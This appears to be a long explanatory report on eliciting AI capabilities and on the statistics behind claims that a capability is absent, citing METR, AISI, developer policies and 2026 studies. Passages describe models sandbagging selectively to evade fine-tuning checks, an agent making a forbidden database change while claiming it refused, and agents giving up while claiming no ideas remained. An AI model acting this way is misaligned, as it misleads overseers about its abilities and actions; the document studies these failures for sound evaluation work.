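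According to METR, signs that a failure is spurious include that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct it, and that the model keeps erring in the same direction. A little training should correct a model that always assumes a task is easier than it looks, but a model that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement, which is a real failure.

Testers classify a failure as real when they see no obvious fix and their own attempts to fix it do not work. This classification is the weak point because it rests on a null result from a search of unknown quality. An outside reviewer can use the transcripts to confirm that the testers followed the procedure, but not to determine whether a better team would have found a fix.

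At the end of elicitation, METR asks the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to beat their test score by much. They don't have to rule out every improvement. If another team tried a hundred strategies and one produced a large gain within a week, the declaration would still have been honest. So the declaration covers the methods people knew about at the time, which is much weaker than claiming that no method within the same budget would work. METR suggests checking such declarations afterwards by asking another team to try to beat the score.

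METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure are distinct in practice. It suggested, but did not require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock lowered the final score.

### Separate data and complete records

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses across its teams. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

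The checklist summary does not define when a tester has exhausted the prompting techniques, and the institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as still-developing norms. It does relate the effort to the people who might misuse the model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published fuller guidance in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends splitting the test items into separate sets. Testers explore by hand on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and measure the final result on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they should not look at while tuning. They should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final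 one.

The split mainly protects against overestimating a model, because it stops testers from reporting a prompt that happened to suit the tuning items. For an inability claim, the record of discarded settings is more useful because it shows what the search covered. The split can even weaken a null result. A 100-item benchmark leaves only 20 to 30 items for the final measurement, and a test that small will more often than not miss a skill the model shows one time in fifty.

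NAAIMES also warns that the company serving a model may run it in a degraded form, for example at lower numerical precision or with wrongly formatted instructions. Testers can catch this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. Otherwise, they may treat a degraded model's failure as evidence that the original lacks a capability, when it is only weak evidence of that. The guidance does not cover agent tests or how to interpret results, so it does not settle how much failure is enough to conclude that a capability is absent.

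### How much does further work add?

If extra elicitation usually adds little, testers can stop early without much risk. The first measurement from METR, also from 2024, supports stopping early, but only after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. METR tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair, web research and numerical estimation. The raw pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30% in the same simple scaffold.

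METR then reworked the prompts and added better tools. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings and used it to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%. The gain was not statistically significant, but each figure had a margin of about six points either way, so the true gain could also be well above eight points. By comparison, the developer's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

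METR says these figures could be too high because it left out some groups of tasks on which an earlier agent never succeeded, which may exaggerate the differences between agents, and because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They could also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous. OpenAI had probably trained its models less on dangerous tasks, so easy improvements may remain there. Overall, METR expected substantial room for improvement.

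The experiment also showed that a tester can easily lower a model's performance through the choice of scaffold. The same model did noticeably worse with two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, than with METR's simplest one.

By 2026, companies had put great effort into their own coding scaffolds, and some readers doubted results that METR had obtained with its general-purpose ones. In February, METR therefore measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR compared each result with the same model's time horizon in the METR scaffold it had already used for that model.

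Neither company's scaffold was significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token allowance barely changed its result. The transcripts suggest that one reason may be that the products are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. Another reason may be that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after it had turned out badly.

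This is good evidence that METR had not missed a large gain from a popular product. It is weaker evidence that either scaffold brought the model near its limit, because two methods can agree while both fall well short of that limit. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the companies' scaffolds were rough, and that a model specially trained for Codex might use it better than GPT-5 did.

Researchers have found much larger gains on a different kind of task. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems a hidden judge would like. Opus could learn the judge's taste only by submitting poems for scores, and it could get only a limited number of scores. When the limit was high, Opus tended to stop long before reaching it.

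The researchers told the model that a near-perfect result was possible and gave it general advice on how to search. They also replaced it, each time it tried to finish, with a fresh copy that received a summary and all the earlier results. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score at every allowance. When GPT-5.5 was used instead of Opus, the sentence saying that the task was learnable alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

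Demanding more effort worked badly. When the researchers told Opus to keep working after each submission, it claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas or reached a plateau, with more than half the allowance unused on average. When they said that the final test would unlock only after it had used 95% of the allowance, it wasted scores on large batches of near-repeats. So neither a model's claim that nothing more will help nor a fully used allowance is good evidence that the model has reached its limit.

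These results are compatible with METR's because the two sets of tasks differ. Most of METR's tasks require a definite answer or a working program, while the poetry tasks let the agent decide when its work was good enough. METR's guidelines class giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so a tester following them would have had to address it. The poetry results cover only five hidden judges in one family of tasks and don't show that agents would improve as much on other tasks.

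### The dispute over hidden capability

In an online debate after the release of GPT-5, researchers argued over how much capability remains hidden in current models. Those who thought a lot remained hidden pointed out that companies move on to the next model before they have explored the last one. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it. On this view, a negative test result is falsely reassuring unless the testers can draw out more than the field will learn to over the following years.

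Their opponents replied that reinforcement learning since GPT-4 had already brought out much of the capability that was easy to reach. They asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with a better scaffold. The other side answered that failing to name one now proves little, because people will know more in three years. That is true, but it would also be true if there were almost nothing left to find. One participant suggested a better test: whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago, given the best elicitation now available, could match today's.

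The two sides relied on different tasks. The sceptics' evidence came mainly from programming, where companies train their models heavily and a program can check the answer. Claude Opus 4, for instance, solved 67% of a set of software repair tasks with little more than a command line, compared with 74% with a fuller scaffold. The other side had a stronger case on messy tasks such as running a small shop or operating a web browser. Anthropic said that many of its shopkeeping agent's mistakes probably came from a lack of scaffolding.

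One of the sceptics proposed bounding the gap by measuring how well a model does on the tasks its developer trained it for, then assuming that with better elicitation it could do just as well on untidy tasks. This assumption is usually cautious, but it fails for any skill at which the model is unusually good. The same sceptic thought a decent elicitation effort could plausibly make models considerably more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. Evidence that better elicitation would add little to a model's programming performance is therefore a poor reason to stop early when testing for dangerous skills.

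### Bounding the user and bounding the model

Elicitation can represent two threats. One is a person who prompts, fine-tunes or builds a scaffold around the model to make it more dangerous. To bound that threat, testers need at least as much skill and labour as such a person would have. The other is the model itself, which might do better in deployment than in the test because something in its real surroundings brings out behaviour that the test did not. More skilled testers help less here, because the question is whether the test result reflects the model's full ability.

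A developer can try to show that a model lacks a capability by fine-tuning the model on it or by prompting a helpful-only version, which is trained to carry out requests without refusing. Either method supports a claim of inability only if several premises hold.

| Method | Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | The developer has listed every likely cause of underperformance | There is a cause nobody thought of |
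| | Helpful-only training removes most of these causes | A cause appears only on a few important tasks |
| | The remaining causes are unlikely | The model can sandbag selectively |
| Fine-tuning on the capability | A model that underperforms on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks | There are few tasks, or the model can tell training from testing |
| | Training penalises underperformance | The people demonstrating or grading the task are worse at it than the model |
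| | The penalty removes underperformance | Training is too brief, or the model never tries the better strategy |

The argument from prompting works best for causes of failure that appear across all tasks. A model with a general aversion to harmful requests will show it on many training tasks, so a developer can train the aversion away by including a few such requests. Sandbagging is harder to remove this way because a model could limit it to the few tasks that matter most.

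Selective sandbagging might still be detectable. A model looks suspicious if it solves hard problems but fails related easy ones, or if its scores suddenly drop below the trend that earlier models followed. But these signs only help for skills whose normal level people can predict. Nobody knows, for example, how well a model should be able to alter its own internal activations to fool a detector, so a poor score on that skill wouldn't raise suspicion.

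Fine-tuning counters sandbagging more directly, provided the sandbagging appears in the training tasks. Suppose ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the test half and is never trained on. If the model sandbags on three, the chance that all three fall in the test half is only about 8%. Sandbagging on a single task, the most worrying case, is therefore the hardest to catch, and adding tasks helps only if several of them trigger the same behaviour.

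Long answers create another difficulty because a model trained on human demonstrations may be able to tell that it did not write them. In principle, it could imitate the demonstrations well and still underperform when continuing its own text. Developers could make this harder by inserting human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points.

Training on human demonstrations can also hold a capable model back, because AI agents do not always work as people do. On one set of research tasks, agents asked for a score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to copy an expert could make it perform worse, and the tester would then mistake the lower score for the limit of the model's ability. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can reinforce only the strategies the model tries. People can reduce this problem by suggesting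 strategies and checking whether the model pursues them competently.

The circuit-broken models are a known counterexample to the last premise, because fine-tuning mostly failed to recover their hidden skill. But that skill was hidden deliberately, and there is no evidence that ordinary training hides skills in a similar way.

### Leaving a margin

Since no search is perfect, a developer can leave room for what it missed. Let S be the score that the testers observed, E the elicitation gap, L the improvement expected before the next test, and T the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. The inability claim is safe if

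S + E + L < T

E, the gain from better elicitation methods that testers missed, is hard to determine because testers could measure it only by finding those methods. They can only estimate it from past cases in which someone later did better. UK AISI reports that elicitation can improve a model by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a margin that looks generous for the next few months of progress may be too small to cover a single overlooked technique.

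METR used a margin in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's rate of progress to April 2026 and took the upper end of the range, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even with a 20-hour time horizon, the model would not be capable enough to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control.

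METR also checked how much its first figure might understate the time horizon. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. The Codex scaffold appeared to lower it to less than an hour. None of these results changed METR's conclusion.

As a rough estimate from these figures, the projection would reach 20 hours if better elicitation multiplied the time horizon by about 1.5 and left the rate of progress unchanged, since the projection would grow by the same factor. Either of METR's corrections is too small to do this, but a doubling like the one in the poetry experiment would take the projection past the level that METR had argued was safe. It would not show that the model was dangerous, because METR placed the danger somewhere above 20 hours.

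The conclusion also depended on statements by OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR published the assessment under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the text. An outside tester can hardly avoid some reliance on the developer, which knows the most about what its model can do, but the resulting inability claim holds only if the developer's statements are true.

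Anthropic once set fixed margins, specifying that its testers would spend 1% of compute on elicitation and leave a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. In October 2024 it replaced both numbers with a general duty to match the efforts adversaries would probably make, and with informal estimates of future progress. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer.

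When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. A rule about how much compute to use would not have prevented the omission, since a team can use the full amount and still forget an obvious method.

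### What developers and regulators require

The main written commitments now specify whom testers must match, but rarely how long they must work. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to approximating what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the system. Its testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testing should include fine-tuning, because an attacker could fine-tune the released model.

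The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. The company aims to test models with suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. It also sets alert thresholds below the level of real concern to leave a safety margin.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. NAAIMES notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires tests to be reproducible, internally valid (they measure what they are supposed to) and externally valid (their results carry over to real conditions). The appendix also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Testing teams should at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse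 the model.

A standard that requires evaluators to match the adversary's skill stays adequate for longer than a fixed budget, because it rises as attackers improve, but it is harder to check. An inspector can easily confirm that a company used 1% of its compute on elicitation, but has to judge whether its team is as good as a hypothetical group of attackers.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, moves further away from fixed tests. For each dangerous capability, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months and to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. The main text sets no minimum amount of elicitation, so Anthropic has to argue in its reports that its search was good enough,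 and outside reviewers have to judge that argument. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information.

### Who has to prove it

These policies also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a company adds safeguards only after a test reveals a dangerous capability, it benefits from weak elicitation, because a test that finds nothing lets it release the model without them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead allowed deployment only if a model's capabilities were sufficiently far from the danger thresholds or stronger safeguards were already in place. Anthropic therefore needed those safeguards before it could deploy a model that might have crossed a threshold.

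Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards even though it had not established that the model could give significant help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. It could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that the capability was absent, and treated inconclusive tests as a reason for caution.

The same thing happened with a different capability in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, though the policy required one only for models past the threshold.

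How good a search has to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. Leaving them out then makes sense only if the chance that the model has the capability is below 1%. If that chance was 20% before testing, a search that finds nothing lowers it that far only if its hit rate, the chance of finding the capability when it is present, is at least about 96%. If the harm would cost only ten times as much as the safeguards, a hit rate of about 56% would be enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the searchers caught one of two locked models, so 96% is a demanding standard.

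Shifting the burden removes the reward for weak testing, but once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out whether its model needs them. The safeguards also block some users' legitimate requests, even if the model never had the dangerous skill.

Most of these safeguards also work only while the developer controls the model. When OpenAI prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it knew that anyone could remove the safeguards and train the model further, so its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in breaking into computer systems.

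The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. This is a much stronger test than prompting the released version, because it puts real effort into the attack that the developer could not prevent. But the comparison depends on OpenAI having elicited o3 well enough to classify it correctly. It also reflects only the training methods of 2025.

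Newer policies still include inability claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledges, as a limitation, that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Even a developer that relies on safeguards has to defend a negative claim. Anthropic recommends making a strong case that attackers will find the restrictions difficult to get around reliably, but admits that it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Still, a company can watch people attack its safeguards and repair them after a breach, whereas it cannot address a hidden skill until somebody finds it.

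## How many trials does a null result need?

Even a skilled team can miss a capability by running too few trials. In METR's experience, an agent's success on the same task can vary a lot from run to run, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the output. A model that fails ten times may therefore succeed on the eleventh. The number of trials determines which success rates a string of failures can rule out, and this is simple to calculate if the trials are independent.

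### No successes in n trials

Suppose a model succeeds on each trial with probability p. The chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, a tester who has just seen n failures can reject that value with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three.

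| Failures in a row | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failures in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the tester would need 459 failures in a row.

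For a persistence claim, the same formula gives a lower bound on the failure rate. If a model fails all 50 trials with a mitigation in place, its failure rate under that mitigation is at least 94%.

The 95% means that a model with a success rate of 1% or more would produce 299 failures in a row at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%. A rate of 1% may also be too high to be safe. Someone who can recognise a success and makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting one from a model with that rate. To bring that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.05%, and showing this would take roughly 5,800 trials without a success.

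### Damage that a single run misses

For n = 1 the formula gives a bound of 95%, so a single clean run rules out almost nothing. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how much this matters for agents that can change a company's records. Nine models worked on 20 tasks in simulated business databases, with a fresh database for every run. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to find irreversible changes outside the task. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a board to approve a change.

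Across 2,128 runs, no model caused damage in every run of any task. In the 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. For the models that Khurdi had held back, the average was 57.5%, but it covers only five pairs, below the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

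Khurdi designed the tasks so that the agent would cause damage on some runs but not others, so the 80% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. It does show that one clean run per task is a poor way to audit an agent that fails intermittently.

Finding no events also means little if the tester can't reliably detect them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a study that found no harm. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. A tester who read only its messages would have recorded those runs as clean. If a scoring method catches half of all events, the upper bound on the event rate roughly doubles, so 299 clean trials only put the rate below about 2%.

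### What a clean result is worth

An upper bound does not directly tell a reader how far to change their mind. For that, the reader needs to compare how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Let p₁ be an elevated rate of harmful output and p₀ an acceptable one. If n independent trials produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

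*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to about 44%. The change is small because even a model with the elevated rate would produce no failures in 520 prompts 59% of the time.

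The same benchmark is much more informative about common failures. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio falls to 0.07, which lowers the reader's probability that the rate is elevated from 50% to 7%. Kaur calculates how many clean trials various conclusions require when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| What the clean result should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
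|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, a null result on that suite can halve the odds but can't support any of the stronger conclusions. These calculations use assumed rates because published estimates of real rates are scarce.

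One harmful output from the 520 prompts can be evidence for or against the higher of two possible failure rates. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. If they are 1% and 0.5%, it divides those odds by about seven, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average. In either case, one reproducible harmful output would refute a claim that the model cannot produce that output at all.

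### Telling the two hypotheses apart

Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure by replacing p₁ with q₁, the procedure's hit rate on models that pose an elevated risk, and p₀ with q₀, its false-alarm rate on acceptable models.

Suppose an expert's attack campaign has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts with q₁ = 0.1% and q₀ = 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence. If the campaign's q₀ were 0.85 instead, five failed campaigns would give a ratio of 0.13, slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If q₀ were also 0.9, no number of failures would provide any evidence.

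The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate does not make an attack a good test. An attack that works on nearly every model is as unlikely to fail on a safe model as on a dangerous one, so a failure doesn't help tell them apart. In capability tests, q₀ can be high because the procedure teaches the skill, as happened with noughts and crosses in the auditing game, or because the scoring accepts weak answers.

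A report of a failed search should therefore give both rates. Testers can estimate q₁ from positive controls, though Kaur finds that almost no laboratory publishes the figure. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models that testers already know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula to get a cautious estimate of how much evidence the null result provides.

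### Testing against a threshold

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable at the threshold. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

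The power of a test is the chance that it reaches a conclusion if that conclusion is true. A plan that requires 299 clean trials often has little power. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, would pass only 22% of the time, and even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. A longer test can allow for a few successes. With one success, the tester needs 473 trials to put the rate below 1%.

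Planning for 299 trials and continuing to 473 if one success turns up raises the error rate. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would have two chances to pass, so it would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise the error rate again. METR's 2024 protocol addresses this problem. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of every task, testers should either run all the tasks again until the interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

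Sequential tests include that correction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them with a bettor who wagers against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 1% of the time, and the bettor, who suspects a rate of 0.1%, starts with one dollar. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the bettor ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, so the tester can check after every trial and reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

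This takes 332 trials if the model never succeeds and 587 if it succeeds once, compared with 299 and 473 when the tester fixes the number in advance. The extra trials are needed because the tester can stop at any time. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is equivalent to Wald's sequential probability ratio test without its rule for stopping in favour of the hypothesis.

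Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. At a 1% threshold, no valid test at the 5% level can stop before 299 clean trials, so the saving must come from cases where a fixed plan would have used more trials than that to allow for occasional successes.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) developed the corresponding method for estimating a model's score. An ordinary confidence interval can fail if the tester stops when the result looks precise enough, so they use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the tester stops. They also tried to save trials by choosing the most informative questions, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

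### When "no significant improvement" means very little

Claims that a mitigation does not help often rest on a different test. Researchers compare the failure rate with and without the mitigation and calculate the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the mitigation did nothing. If this p-value is above 0.05, they report no significant improvement. But Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, stresses that a p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no effect but never for it. *Replication of null results* notes that even a study with 80% power misses a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time. Smaller studies miss it more often.

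A non-significant result can still be consistent with a large effect, as a comparison in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) shows. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another, with four answers improving and one getting worse. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time, so the improvement was not significant, but the 95% interval for the change ran from 7 points worse to 37 points better. Even when Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid problems under either prompt, the data were consistent with a difference of up to 16 points in either direction.

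To show that a mitigation makes no important difference, researchers have to choose in advance the smallest difference that would be important, say m points. They can then run an equivalence test, which usually consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an improvement of at least m points and one to rule out a decline that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

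A persistence claim needs only the test against an improvement, since a mitigation that makes things worse also fails to fix the problem. If each case runs once with the mitigation and once without it, the approximate number of cases is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d/m²

Here d is the share of cases whose outcome changes in either direction. The first number in the brackets sets the error rate at 5%, and the second gives 80% power if the mitigation has no effect. If 20% of outcomes change, researchers need 124 cases to rule out a 10-point improvement and 495 to rule out a 5-point one. With 20 cases, they could expect to rule out only improvements of about 25 points or more.

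The formula comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which uses it to plan both tests together. It is too optimistic for that purpose, because either test can fail and the chance that both succeed is only 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 40% more cases.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated an equivalence margin in advance. In 145 of the study's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed and original models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A mitigation with no net effect may likewise fix some cases and break others, in which case a more selective version might work.

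*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) states a null result well. It tested whether a training method had changed which questions a model could answer. With about 500 to 700 questions per test, the data ruled out overall changes larger than 2 to 3 points, and the paper claims only that the model's abilities stayed the same within that resolution. It adds that smaller changes on individual questions could have gone unnoticed.

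*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that safety studies have enough participants for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a concern. The recommendation is for experiments on whether AI helps people do harm, where missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm.

### The best of twenty useless prompts

A search over many mitigations creates the opposite problem, because some useless ones will look good by chance. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time and a team tries twenty prompts that have no effect, with 50 independent trials each. The observed failure rates will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of

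√(0.3 × 0.7/50) = 6.5 percentage points

The lowest of twenty such rates averages roughly 18%, about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. If only one prompt had been tested, 9 failures in 50 trials would look like a significant improvement, because a useless prompt does that well only 4% of the time. But if twenty useless prompts are tested, the chance that at least one does that well is 56%.

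The team should therefore re-test the winner on held-out cases. A useless prompt will still fail on about 30% of them, and the chance that it fails on 18 or fewer of 100 new cases is below 1%. The team could instead demand stronger evidence from the start. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, so with twenty prompts a winner would need six failures or fewer out of 50.

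In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the systems used the same 16 items for every choice, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. With 16 items, the validation scores of two established prompt optimisers overstated the gain by up to 26 points (GEPA) and 7 points (MIPROv2). Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

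*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this happens even if the model learns nothing from the test items.

Chance can also hide a mitigation that works. Suppose one of the twenty prompts lowers the true failure rate from 30% to 20%. With 50 trials per prompt, it would have the lowest observed failure rate only about four times in ten. Otherwise, the team would pick a useless prompt that got lucky, see it fail the re-test, and end up with a false null result. Teams can reduce this risk by re-testing several of the best candidates and correcting for the number re-tested.

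Correcting for multiple tests can make a safety evaluation stricter or more lenient, depending on what the tests assume. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's tests assume that a capability is present, so a correction makes it harder to declare the capability absent. For ten capabilities, the Bonferroni method would require 528 clean trials each instead of 299. But a developer who will release a model only if all ten tests come out clean needs no correction, because a capability above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections because their tests assume that AI gives no extra help, so a correction makes it easier to miss a real danger.

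### Sixty failed prompts

The formula for zero events also applies to the mitigations themselves. Suppose a team draws 60 prompts at random from some source, such as a particular model asked to write remedies, and every one fails. The team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the prompts from that source work. But if the source can produce a million different prompts, nearly 49,000 of them could still work.

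A null result also doesn't show that another team with the same budget would fail. If 4.9% of prompts work, a team that draws 60 new ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. To be 95% confident that the second team has no more than a 10% chance of finding one, the first team would need to try 1,706 prompts and see all of them fail, which is about 28 times as many as the second team will try. Showing that others are unlikely to succeed with a budget of B therefore requires a search much larger than B, even when everyone draws prompts from the same source.

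The bound also depends on which population it is meant to cover. Khurdi tested 60 pairs of held-out model and task and found none that caused damage on every run, which puts an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of pairs that do. But only five of the 60 pairs caused any damage, so the upper bound among damaging pairs is 45.1%. Similarly, 60 failures with prompts written by one model put no bound on how often prompts from experts or an optimiser would work.

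The calculation assumes that the team would recognise a working prompt. If each prompt gets so few trials that the team would miss half of the working ones, the limit rises to nearly 10%.

### When the trials are not independent

Real trials are often less informative than these formulas assume. Test writers commonly produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.1. If failures follow a beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for clustered data, a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 about 23% of the time, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent.

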